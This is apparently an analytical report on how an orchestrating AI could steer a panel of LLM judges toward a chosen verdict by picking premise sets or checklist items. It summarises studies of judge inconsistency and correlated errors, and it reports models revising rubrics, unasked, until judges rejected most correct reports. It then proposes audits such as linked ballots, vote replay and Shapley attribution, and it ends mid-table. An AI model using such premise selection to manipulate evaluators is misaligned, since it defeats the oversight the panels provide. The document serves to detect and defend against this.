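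In the other comparison, the judge either answered ten RAGTruth checks one by one from a list or read the same checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict. It passed 41.2 per cent of faithful responses with the list and 75.0 per cent with the paragraph. Asgari and colleagues attribute the difference to aggregation, because a judge that reads the paragraph as a whole doesn't fail an otherwise faithful response over one borderline inference.

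The list can be so strict that Sonnet fails a response the annotators accepted. One such response said that the software company Oracle had two chief executives because its founder had stepped down. According to the source, he had stepped down and named two people to replace him. With the list, Sonnet failed the response on two checks, one against inferences beyond the source and the other against answers the source doesn't support. Sonnet passed the same response when asked only for an overall verdict.

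The paragraph resembles a direct vote and the list resembles a vote on the premises, but the gap between their results has a different cause from the discursive dilemma. A consistent judge that rejects one check must also reject a standard that requires all ten. Sonnet often rejected a check without rejecting the standard, so its overall judgments didn't follow the connection rule behind the checklist. An orchestrator could exploit this inconsistency even if the committee had only one member.

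On a panel of consistent judges, splitting an "and" rule can only help an output pass, but splitting the paragraph into checks made Sonnet stricter. A real panel might show both effects, so an orchestrator couldn't be sure from the theory alone which format would produce more approvals. The format also doesn't always matter. On the security reports, Sonnet passed 97.9 per cent of correct reports when the handwritten checks were in a paragraph and 95.8 per cent when they were in a list. With the twelve generated checks, it passed 4.2 per cent in either format. A report either recommends a repair or it doesn't, which leaves less room for the borderline judgments that mattered on RAGTruth.

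### What splitting questions can gain

An orchestrator can also have good reason to divide a question. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents *recursive rubric decomposition*, a method for writing checks that help a judge choose the better of two responses.

A model reads the task and eight sample responses, then proposes checks. If more than two of the samples satisfy a check, the check is too broad to tell good responses from weaker ones, so the model splits it into narrower checks. The method then discards checks that overlap with others and checks that favour a response from a weaker model over one from a stronger model. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On one benchmark, the average number of checks rose from 7.4 to about 20.

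The judge picks the response whose satisfied checks have the higher total weight. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on its probability of choosing wrongly, which falls as the ratio (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw) rises. The vector w contains the checks' weights, μ measures how strongly each check points towards the better response, and Σ describes how much their errors vary and overlap. If all m checks have equal weight, strength μ, error variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two errors, the ratio becomes mμ² / (σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)). It grows in proportion to the number of checks if their errors are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.5 it never exceeds 2μ²/σ², however many checks there are. Splitting a question into more checks therefore helps most when the new checks add information that the others lack.

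Shen and colleagues tested the method on JudgeBench, with 350 difficult pairs of responses, and on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), with about 10,000 pairs that people had compared. The table shows how often two older models chose the right response.

| Checks available to the judge | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
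| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The full method improved accuracy in all four columns, by up to 17.7 percentage points. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, sample responses alone accounted for 11.2 of those points. In the other three columns, checks written from sample responses did slightly worse than no checks, and accuracy rose above the no-checks level only after further splitting and filtering.

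These gains don't contradict the poor results with the generated security checks. Shen and colleagues compare weighted totals, so an irrelevant check that neither response satisfies has no effect on the choice. In the security experiment, one irrelevant check was enough to fail a correct report.

But an orchestrator that studies sample responses to write better checks also learns which responses will score higher on them. The filter then keeps or discards each check according to which model's response scores higher on it. Shen and colleagues treat the stronger model's response as the better one, which is a sensible approximation when nobody has labelled the responses. An orchestrator that favoured a different model's response could use the same procedure to select checks that help that response win.

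### Design, tendency or accident

Suppose an orchestrator asks the release committee about p and r, and the committee holds the release back. The orchestrator may have seen the members' views and chosen r to block the release. If its training rewarded it whenever a committee stopped a release, it may instead have learned to favour questions that lead to that result, without working out the effect of r in this case. Or it may have chosen r by accident, by reusing the question from a test the company already had for comparing the security and correctness results. The subquestions and the decision are the same in all three cases.

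Asgari and colleagues provide evidence that models tend to revise checks in ways that reject more correct reports, even when nobody asks them to. They had models review the handwritten security checks over four rounds, looking for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch. Before the revisions, Sonnet passed 97.2 per cent of correct reports. With Opus's revised checks, Sonnet passed 5.6 per cent in one run and 11.1 per cent in another. The rate fell to 5.6 per cent with Haiku's revisions and to 63.9 per cent with Sonnet's own.

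All three models added requirements that reports recommend repairs. The original checks for the 12 environments contained one such requirement, and the revised checks contained between 11 and 13. The models are unlikely to have made such similar changes by chance, but the experiment doesn't show where the preference came from, and it may be particular to Claude models. When Opus could only delete or merge checks, the pass rate did not fall.

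Revisions could also make a rubric less strict. Another rubric, which Opus had written with the help of 36 labelled reports, included an open question about whether a report had missed any other real weakness. With this question, the judge caught every report that omitted a problem the original author hadn't anticipated. During self-review, Opus deleted the question in nearly every environment, once calling it "the vague completeness check". The judge then caught only 25.0 per cent of these omissions in one run and 8.3 per cent in the other. Whether the revisions made a rubric stricter or looser, they brought it closer to what the reviser seemed to consider a good report.

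The same thing happened with the human-labelled data. After Opus learned from labelled examples which RAGTruth responses people accepted, Sonnet passed 71.4 per cent of faithful responses. One round of self-review lowered this to 46.4 per cent. On SummEdits, it lowered the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4 to 54.9 per cent.

An orchestrator acting in good faith may not notice such a change. Asgari and colleagues also had a model write test reports for its own checks and the verdicts it expected. The judge's verdicts matched the expected ones on 71 or 72 of the 72 tests in every round, yet the judge passed only 5.6 per cent of the correct reports. The model had written its test reports to the same standard as its checks, including the advice on repairs. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the rate above 80 per cent.

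## Whether model panels fit the theory's assumptions

The theorems, and the counts of how often an orchestrator can switch a decision, assume idealised members. Each member has one answer to every question, whatever else the orchestrator asks, and its answers are consistent with one another. A reversal also requires the members to disagree in a particular way, and is impossible when a majority agrees on every question. Language models meet these assumptions only in part. When a model's answers vary or contradict one another, the orchestrator can gain power that the theory doesn't account for.

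### Fixed answers

Dietrich and List represent a member's judgments as a function that assigns one value to each issue. A language model instead generates a new answer each time from the text it is given, including the wording of the question and anything else in the same session.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict follows the meaning of the criterion. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians, and had a model rewrite a criterion for each to mean the opposite. The judge, a small model named Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, assessed the same response against both versions. It should have changed its verdict every time, but it kept the same verdict in 83.2 per cent of cases when Google's Gemma had written the response and in 67.8 per cent when Meta's LLaMA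 had.

Almost all of these were double rejections, in which the judge found that the response met neither the criterion nor its opposite. Some of these rejections may be correct. For example, if one criterion requires a response to recommend a vaccine and the other requires it to advise against the vaccine, a response that never mentions vaccines meets neither. Bagaria and colleagues checked the rewritten criteria by hand, but even when two criteria are opposites, a response does not always meet exactly one of them.

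Their other experiment is less open to this objection. They kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge two responses, one written to meet it and one to violate it. The judge got both right in only 186 of 493 pairs. It gave both responses the same verdict in 219 pairs, and in the other 88 it accepted the bad response and rejected the good one.

In the theory, a member that rejects "the program is secure" accepts "the program is insecure", so the orchestrator can ask about either one. This fails for a member that tends to reject whatever criterion it sees. If the orchestrator asks three such members whether the program is secure and whether its output is correct, they answer no to both questions, and the release is held back. If it asks whether the program is insecure and whether its output is wrong, they again answer no to both, and the release ships. Rewording the questions reverses the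 decision, even though the members agree with one another in both cases. A member's yes or no counts as a judgment on the stated premise only if the member would give the opposite answer to the premise's negation.

Wording can also make a member more likely to answer yes. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests models on the same conclusion in affirmative and negated forms, and notes that a question beginning "Is it not probable that" can sound like an invitation to agree.

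Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than the models an orchestrator would choose today, and newer models can be much steadier. The Claude judges that Asgari and colleagues tested rarely changed an answer when a checklist became longer or shorter, but the questions were mostly clear-cut ones about security reports. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) found larger shifts on a harder task. Each judge read a claim with evidence for or against it and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict 29.3 per cent of the time.

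When Xu had the model list the evidence on each side before giving its verdict, the share of conflicting claims that got a one-sided verdict fell to 18.0 per cent. But among claims whose evidence is one-sided according to the dataset, the share the model called conflicting rose from 9 to 20 per cent. The claims and evidence were the same, so asking about the evidence on each side first had changed the verdicts. The definitions of the verdicts had a larger effect. When Xu cut the instructions to a short definition of each of the four labels, one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims rose to 63.3 per cent.

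A model's verdict can change even when the question stays the same. Xu ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, with the same prompt and with settings meant to remove randomness. The two services returned different verdicts on 62 of 279 claims, or 22 per cent. An orchestrator that changes the premises and gets a different answer therefore cannot conclude from one run that the premises caused the difference.

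### Consistency

Theorists build consistency into the definition of a profile. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), for example, defines a profile as a list of rational judgment sets, one for each individual, so a profile can't include a member that contradicts itself.

Suppose a member of the release committee answers yes to "secure" (p), yes to "correct" (q), no to "p and q have the same truth value" (r) and no to "may ship" (c). Its answers fit none of the four worlds.

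| Questions the orchestrator asks | This member's answers | Result for the release |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | Yes, yes | Ships |
| p and r | Yes, no | Held back |
| q and r | Yes, no | Held back |
| c | No | Held back |

This member's judgment on the conclusion is unclear, because it answered no but its answers on p and q imply yes. The majority gave the same four contradictory answers in the original release example, but here they all come from one member.

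Such a member can create what looks like a discursive dilemma in a panel. If a second member thinks the program is both secure and correct, and a third thinks it is neither, the panel accepts p and q by 2 to 1 but rejects c by 2 to 1. If the inconsistent member changed any one of its answers on p, q and c, its answers would be consistent, and the panel's votes on the premises would agree with its vote on the conclusion. The clash therefore comes from one member's mistake, but someone who saw only the vote totals could not tell that.

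The guarantee for a majority that shares one complete world doesn't apply either, because this member's answers don't describe a single consistent world. A committee of three copies of it would agree on every question, but the orchestrator could still choose the outcome by choosing the premises.

#### How often models contradict themselves

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, measured this kind of inconsistency in a task with an official connection rule. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, has a method for rating how likely a clinical trial is to be biased. An assessor answers 22 questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. A decision map turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk in each of five areas, and the worst of these generally becomes the overall rating. Huang and colleagues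 gave ten models 626 such assessments and compared each model's direct rating of an area with the rating that Cochrane's map derives from the model's own answers.

The two ratings matched 87.6 per cent of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 78.7 per cent for GPT 5.1. Qwen3 32B had the lowest figure, 51.4 per cent. Only 45.1 per cent of Gemini's assessments were consistent all the way from the first question to the overall rating. The final rule, which derives the overall rating from the area ratings, is simple, and the models' ratings followed it at least 94 per cent of the time. Most of the contradictions arose where the rule was complicated.

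A mismatch doesn't always mean that a model contradicts itself, because the model may be applying its own rule instead of Cochrane's. Either way, an orchestrator faces a direct rating that differs from the derived one. The derived rating may be the better one, because it agreed with human experts more often in seven of the eight models for which Huang and colleagues discuss the comparison. The gain ranged from almost nothing for GPT 5.1 to 23.5 percentage points for Qwen3 32B. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement was 70.8 per cent with the derived rating and 67.9 per cent with the direct one.

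Xu's judges similarly gave verdicts that didn't match what they could identify in the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra had given a one-sided verdict on 44 of the claims labelled as conflicting. In a new session, Xu showed it the same evidence and asked only whether it contained material support and material refutation. The model answered yes for 29 of the 44 and quoted a passage for each side. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same for 28 of its 45 one-sided verdicts. The original task's instructions were to return "conflicting" for such mixed evidence, so both models' answers to the two questions broke the connection rule. Two other models failed a check, set in advance, of whether the second question was a reliable test, so their results are inconclusive.

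Models also contradict themselves in simpler tests. *CAPE* (2025) gave models 73 pairs of opposed statements, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say", and the models had trouble giving opposite answers to the two statements in a pair. According to *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026), models that answer questions about images sometimes confirm more than one option of a multiple-choice question when they have to say yes or no to each.

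#### When the criteria don't settle the conclusion

A member can also go wrong because the connection rule is incomplete. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare two answers to a question about getting to a university campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. A rubric with a check for each of these four merits gives each answer two passes, so it doesn't determine which is better unless it also specifies how much each check matters. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for a judge picking a winner without declaring a premise about how much the checks matter.

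In the main test, judges received a table showing which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. The instructions allowed a judge to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, the judge had to report a tie or an undetermined result. Judges were not allowed to weigh the criteria or count them. Six open-weight models, running without extended reasoning, handled every clear win and every tie correctly. But on 1,345 pairs where each response was better on at least one criterion, they wrongly named a winner 8.9 to 81.1 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

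Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the responses. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same response both times, it chose the one that won on more criteria, even though the instructions prohibited this majority rule.

Models with reasoning switched on made this mistake in only 2 of 9,720 judgments, but better reasoning can't supply a missing rule. The reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders and never named a winner when it had the explicit rule. When the rubric left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it didn't state the premise it had relied on.

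If the criteria conflict and no rule ranks them, the premises don't determine the conclusion, which undermines the comparison between voting on premises and voting on the conclusion. Members who vote directly on the conclusion then rely on their own unstated views of which criteria matter most, so two members could agree on every premise and still vote differently without either contradicting itself. An orchestrator that adds a ranking rule after seeing the answers can choose between the outcomes the criteria leave open.

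Consistency also doesn't guarantee that the premises are right. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on pairs of responses for which four human raters all agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, the model named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments. In all 16, its own assessment of the criteria put one response ahead with no conflict, so it had followed the rule, but from different premises than the raters'.

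### Disagreement

With two premises, an orchestrator can reverse the conclusion of a committee of consistent members only if they split on all three questions, p, q and r. If they all agree on p, for instance, only two possible worlds remain, and with an odd number of members one of the two must have a majority. The figure of 28.1 per cent for switchable profiles rests on the assumption that members' views are unrelated, which makes such splits common.

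Language models' views are substantially correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

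Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail on the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

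The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items and its best single member on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges on the actual panel were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli found similar results under other conditions. Effective votes ranged from 1.94 to 2.48 across three language datasets, several prompts and a test of which of two responses is better, and were lowest when the models were asked to reason step by step. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either, since the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from two companies. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators would have had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. *Reasoning as Pattern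 Matching* (2026) likewise found that particular reasoning errors were very consistent across 46 open-weight models.

At least one of Kohli's nine judges still dissented on 681 of the 1,000 items, although Kohli had deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But one dissenter isn't enough to make a reversal possible, because the other eight may still agree on every premise. Each item also posed only one question, so the results don't show how often models split across linked premises.

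#### Why a more varied panel can be easier to steer

A simple model shows how correlated errors limit the orchestrator. Suppose each of three consistent members is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors on p and q. In a share r of cases all three make identical judgments, and in the rest they judge independently, so the correlation between their errors is r. The equivalent premise sets lead to different worlds exactly when the members hold three different worlds. This happens in 26.5 per cent of the cases where they judge independently and never where they judge identically.

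| Correlation between members' errors | Majority right about a given premise | Premise sets lead to different worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 75.1% | 16.1% |
| 0.20 | 76.7% | 21.2% |
| 0 | 78.4% | 26.5% |

Kohli recommends panels of models that differ in how they process information, and calculates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes. In the three-member model, the same change makes the majority slightly more accurate on each premise, but it also makes cases with conflicting premise sets about a third more common. Members with more independent views can correct one another's mistakes, but they also give an orchestrator more chances to combine one member's answer on p with another's on q.

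Correlation is still a poor safeguard, because members that err together give the wrong answer under every premise set. Raising each member's accuracy is better, because it makes the majority right more often and the premise sets less likely to conflict. If independent members were right about each premise 90 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about it 97.2 per cent of the time, and the premise sets would lead to different worlds in only 4.9 per cent of cases. Diversity also stops helping the orchestrator to switch between equivalent sets once a committee is very large, provided that members are right more often than not about p, q and r, because the majorities are then almost always correct and correct answers can't contradict one another.

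Real panels seem to contain both shared errors and useful dissent. Xu also examined a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. On claims labelled as conflicting, the panel returned 27 one-sided verdicts for which all three votes were available. All three members agreed on 14 of these, while in the other 13 two members outvoted a third that had declined to take a side. Replacing one of the majority with a more independent model might have corrected some of those 13 verdicts, but it would also have given an orchestrator more disagreement to use.

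### Separating the vote from changed answers

If an orchestrator changes the questions and the conclusion changes too, the vote may have combined the same judgments differently, or the members may have answered differently. An experiment could tell these apart by collecting all the answers before it applies any premise set:

1. Choose a set of cases, a panel of models and an explicit connection rule. Keep the model versions, hosting services and settings fixed.
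2. Ask each member about p, q, r and c in four separate sessions, so that no answer can influence another. Repeat each question several times and record the most common answer.
3. Freeze these answers, then calculate the verdict under {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}, and from a direct vote on c.
4. Run the panel live with each premise set, putting the questions to the members together, as an orchestrator normally would.
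5. Repeat the live runs without changing anything, to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

Write F(A) for the verdict from the frozen answers under premise set A and L(A) for the verdict from a live run, with 1 for shipping and 0 for holding back. The live difference between two premise sets then splits into two parts:

L(A) − L(B) = [F(A) − F(B)] + [(L(A) − F(A)) − (L(B) − F(B))]

The first bracket is the effect of aggregation, because the answers behind F(A) and F(B) are the same. The second is the effect of changes in the answers, including changes due to chance. The two effects can cancel. If the frozen answers lead to shipping the release under {p, q} and holding it back under {p, r}, but the live panel ships it both times, it would seem from the live runs alone that the choice of premises made no difference.

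| Comparison | What a changed verdict indicates |
|---|---|
| Frozen answers, two premise sets, every member consistent | A reversal in the theory's sense |
| Frozen answers, two premise sets, some member inconsistent | A reversal that may come from a member contradicting itself |
| Frozen and live answers, same premise set | Changed answers or chance |
| Two live runs, same premise set | Chance |

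The first two rows need separate counts, because only the first tests the theory on members that satisfy its assumptions. The experiment would also need many cases, because if the panel behaved like the simple model with a correlation of 0.39, the equivalent premise sets would lead to different worlds in only about 160 of 1,000 cases, and the release decision would change in fewer.

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that ran this experiment on a panel of language models. Huang and colleagues come closest. They compare a model's direct conclusion with the one its own answers imply, but they test single models on one fixed set of premises. Asgari and colleagues use both stored answers and live runs, but they also test one judge at a time. Neither study shows how often a real panel's conclusion would reverse if different premises were chosen while its members' answers stayed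 fixed.

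## What can be detected, and from which records

Even a good estimate of how often model panels reverse would not tell a developer whether one particular verdict depended on the questions. Suppose the orchestrator asked the release committee whether the program is secure (p) and whether security and correctness have the same truth value (r), and the committee held the release back. A developer who suspects the orchestrator of steering the committee could ask three things:

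1. Could another premise set have reversed this verdict?
2. Did the orchestrator's choice of premises decide it?
3. Did the orchestrator make that choice in order to get this verdict?

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. If company policy tells the orchestrator to ask about security (p) and correctness (q), other premises might reverse the verdict, but the orchestrator did not choose these. An orchestrator that copied its questions from an old test may have determined the verdict without choosing the questions for that purpose.

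| Question | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Could another premise set have reversed the verdict? | Every member's answers, kept together; the connection rule; a list of alternative premise sets |
| Did the orchestrator's choice decide it? | Also the questions the committee would otherwise have answered, and who wrote the ones it did answer |
| Was that the purpose? | Also the same records for many tasks, and what the orchestrator knew when it wrote the questions |

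### Why vote totals are not enough

Suppose the only record shows that p and q each passed 2 to 1. At least two different committees could have produced it.

| | Two dissenters | One dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Secure and correct | Secure and correct |
| Member 2 | Only secure | Secure and correct |
| Member 3 | Only correct | Neither |
| Vote on p | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |
| Vote on q | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 |
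| Vote on r | No, 2 to 1 | Yes, 3 to 0 |
| Equivalent premise sets that ship the release | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A reversal is possible only if the vote against p and the vote against q came from different members. Each vote could have come from any of the three members, which makes nine combinations, six of them with different members. If all nine are equally likely, the chance that a reversal was possible is two in three. It is lower if one member is stricter than the others and tends to cast both negative votes. The panel that Shaik and colleagues used to grade answers about Office files may have had such a member, since most of its disagreements involved the same model.

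Lopsided vote totals can rule out a reversal. If a committee of nine passes each premise 8 to 1, at least seven members accept both, so r passes too and all three premise sets give the same verdict.

With two premises, an auditor who knows how many members accept each one only needs to know how many accept both to work out the vote on r. If a of the n members accept p, b accept q and x accept both, then n − a − b + 2x accept r. Suppose there are three members and each premise gets two votes. With two dissenters, x is 1, so 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1 member accepts r. With one dissenter, x is 2, and all three members accept r. A consistent member accepts the conclusion, c, exactly when it accepts both premises, so a committee could find x by also counting votes on c.

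With three premises there are eight worlds, and an auditor has to know how many members hold each one to work out every possible vote. The simplest solution is to keep *linked ballots*, which store all of a member's answers together and don't need to include names.

Some systems build a similar record for another purpose. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) object that majority voting discards the members' reasoning. Their system, AgentAuditor, splits each member's written reasoning into steps, merges steps that mean much the same, and arranges them in a tree. It also records which members took each step. For the release committee, the step "the program is secure" would list members 1 and 2. The tree would then divide into "the output is correct", listing member 1, and "the output is wrong", listing member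 2.

Yang and colleagues use the tree to choose better answers by having a model compare the evidence at the points where members diverge. With small open-weight models, this was on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. An auditor could use the same tree to reconstruct the profile. However, the tree covers only what the members wrote down, and a mistaken merger could attribute to a member a judgment it never made.

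If the orchestrator sends each question to different members, no ballot contains a complete judgment. Suppose members 1 to 3 vote on p, members 4 to 6 vote on q, and both premises pass 2 to 1. To find out what the committee would have concluded if the premises had been p and r, the auditor needs answers on r from members 4 to 6. Those answers depend on what these members think about p, which nobody asked them. The auditor has to put new questions to the same models, and since a model's answers can vary between runs, the new answers are only an estimate of what the models would have answered at the time.

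In the same way, an auditor can examine the choice of who votes on which question. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues study this choice under the name "control by bundling judges" in *Computational Aspects of Manipulation and Control in Judgment Aggregation*. Suppose two of six members think the program is secure and correct, two think it is only secure, and two think it is only correct. There are 20 ways to pick three members to vote on security and leave correctness to the other three. Only two of the six members would ship the release, but it ships under 14 of these splits and fails under the other six, with the same questions each time.

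### Replaying the vote

Once an auditor has complete judgments, it can replay the vote without the members:

1. Collect each member's full judgment, from linked ballots or new questions. Set aside members whose answers contradict one another and report them separately.
2. List the alternative premise sets to test, before calculating any results.
3. For each set, derive every member's answers from its recorded judgment, take the majority on each premise, and deduce the conclusion.
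4. Report the share of alternatives that flip the verdict, and name them.

In the developer's case, the orchestrator asked about p and r. If the members split as in the original release example, {p, q} flips the verdict and {q, r} doesn't, so the share is one half. If the orchestrator had asked about p and q and the committee had shipped the release, both alternatives would flip the verdict.

The replay assumes members would have given the same answers if the orchestrator had asked other questions. Asgari and colleagues tested a similar assumption for single judges. They used stored answers to work out how a judge would grade reports with a revised rubric, then had it grade the reports from scratch with four such rubrics. The results were within 4.2 percentage points of the replay on every measure. A replay that derives a member's answer on r from its answers on p and q requires a stronger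 assumption, because the member may never have considered r.

For k premises, there are (2ᵏ)! / (2ᵏ · k!) equivalent sets, including the original. Two premises have 3 such sets, so the auditor has only two alternatives to test. Three premises have 840, which a computer can check quickly, and four have about 54 billion. For four premises, a random sample of 10,000 sets would usually give the share that flip the conclusion to within about one percentage point.

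Suppose a release must be secure, correct and documented, and three members hold three different worlds. We can count how many of the 840 premise sets lead to each world by wording every question so that member 1 answers no. The other two members then have different sets of answers, each with at least one yes. There are 7 × 6 = 42 possible pairs of these answer sets, all equally common among the premise sets. The committee adopts member 1's world if no question gets a yes from both of the others, which is true of 12 pairs. So 12/42 of the premise sets, or 240, lead to member 1's world, and by the same argument 240 lead to each of the other two members' worlds. The remaining 120 are spread evenly over the five worlds that no member holds, 24 for each.

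| Members' views | Premise sets that ship | Premise sets that hold back |
|---|---|---|
| One member thinks the program meets all three conditions | 240 | 600 |
| No member thinks so | 24 | 816 |

An orchestrator that gets a release approved against the view of every member must have used one of 24 premise sets out of 840. Of the 839 alternatives, 816 (97 per cent) would reverse the verdict. If it had asked about the three conditions separately, and each had failed 2 to 1, only 24 of the alternatives (3 per cent) would have reversed it. The share of alternatives that reverse the verdict helps an auditor tell a contrived result from one that most premise sets support. But it gives all 840 sets equal weight, and almost nobody would use most of them.

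### Which alternatives belong on the list

An unrestricted search is useless for checking whether some equivalent premise set flips the verdict when there are three or more premises. Whenever three members hold three different worlds, the orchestrator can find a premise set that leads to any world it wants. The auditor would have to flag even a case where every member opposed a release and the committee held it back after voting on the policy's three conditions.

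The list should therefore contain only questions that someone could reasonably have asked. The standards for choosing premises (an authority's rules, the members' reasons, independence and accuracy) can guide the selection, and the members must be able to answer the questions. For the three-part release policy, an auditor might keep the three conditions and a version that merges two of them into one question. The auditor would drop the question whether the program "meets all three conditions, or at least one of the first two but not the third".

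People can reasonably disagree about where to draw this line. The question r looks contrived for a software release, but a question of the same logical form was natural in the debate about Bonn and Berlin. Cariani and colleagues suggest that a group might sometimes prioritize its questions by urgency.

Whoever writes the list also gains some of the orchestrator's power. An auditor who leaves r off the list will find no alternative that flips the release, and one who fills the list with variations on r will find many. Fixing the list before anyone sees the answers makes it harder to skew, as does letting both the orchestrator's operator and the people affected propose alternatives. If the auditor gives the result for each set of premises, readers can judge for themselves which sets are reasonable.

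Statisticians have a similar problem. An analyst has to decide which outliers to exclude, which variables to transform and what to adjust for, and different defensible decisions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst varies these decisions systematically and reports how the conclusion changes. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended questions that people ask language models. It notes that a data analysis has known stages at which someone makes a choice, but for an open-ended question it is less clear even what kinds of choices to vary. This difficulty also affects premise sets.

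A fixed list can miss choices that matter. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bertran and colleagues had AI agents test one hypothesis on one dataset, with fairly general instructions to try different ideas. Of 1,120 choices the agents made, about a third did not fit any category on a list fixed in advance. In one example, a choice missing from the list changed the conclusion. An auditor who tests only premise sets from a standard list could likewise miss one that changes the committee's conclusion.

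Changing one question at a time may not be enough to detect a reversal. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that no single choice fully separated analyses with a positive result from those with a negative one, so the sign depended on combinations of choices. Testing a committee therefore means trying whole premise sets, including ones that differ from the original on several questions.

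### Whether the choice decided the verdict

To find out whether the orchestrator's choice decided a verdict, an auditor has to know what the verdict would have been without it. This is easy if company policy prescribes p and q. The committee would have shipped the release if it had voted on those premises, but it voted on p and r and held the release back, so the departure from policy decided the verdict. The auditor should still check whether the orchestrator made that departure, because a user may have edited the questions or the company may have supplied a template.

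Without a prescribed set, the auditor can at best give a probability. Suppose the members of a committee on Bonn and Berlin split the way the release committee did, and all three pairs of motions are equally good. Moving both institutions then passes under one pair and fails under the other two. A chair who picked a pair at random would get the move with probability one third, so a chair who deliberately picked the pair that passes it raised the probability to one. A fourth acceptable way of asking would change the one-third figure.

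For a rubric with many checks, the auditor may also want to know which ones were responsible for the verdict. Asgari and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, which divides a joint result among contributors by averaging the difference each makes over all the orders in which they could be added. Suppose an output has to pass every check, and the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first check that the output fails is added. If the output fails |F| checks, each of them is equally likely to be the one that changes the verdict, so each gets a share of 1/|F|, and the checks that the output passes get nothing.

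Here is the calculation for four checks and five outputs, in an example from the same paper:

| Output | Label | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | A: 1 |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A, B: 1/2 each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C, D: 1/3 each |
| 4 | Correct | D | D: 1 |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

A check gets credit for its share in failing a flawed output and blame for its share in failing a correct one. Check A has 1.5 units of credit, B about 0.83, and C and D a third each, but D also has one unit of blame. Deleting A would let flawed output 1 pass, since no other check catches it. Deleting D would let the correct output 4 pass without letting any flawed output through, because B and C still catch output 3. Deleting B or C alone changes no results, but the auditor has to recalculate after each deletion, because if both were deleted, only D would catch output 3.

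Claude models deleted 186 checks when they revised the security rubrics. This method showed that 78 of the deleted checks had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and that only two had contributed to failing a correct report.

Shapley attribution doesn't replace a replay. When the release committee accepts p and rejects r, the method attributes the whole failure to r. This directs the auditor to the right question, but it doesn't show that the committee would have shipped the release if it had voted on q instead of r, because the Shapley value compares a rubric only with shorter versions of itself. When the committee votes on p and q and ships the release, no check has failed, so the method has nothing to attribute, even though either of the other premise sets would have reversed the verdict.

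### Controlling changes to the questions

A company can also limit in advance how an orchestrator changes its questions. Asgari and colleagues tested four *gates*, rules that decide which proposed changes to a rubric take effect. They applied the gates to ten series of revisions in which a model had made a rubric worse over four rounds.

| Gate | What it blocks | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
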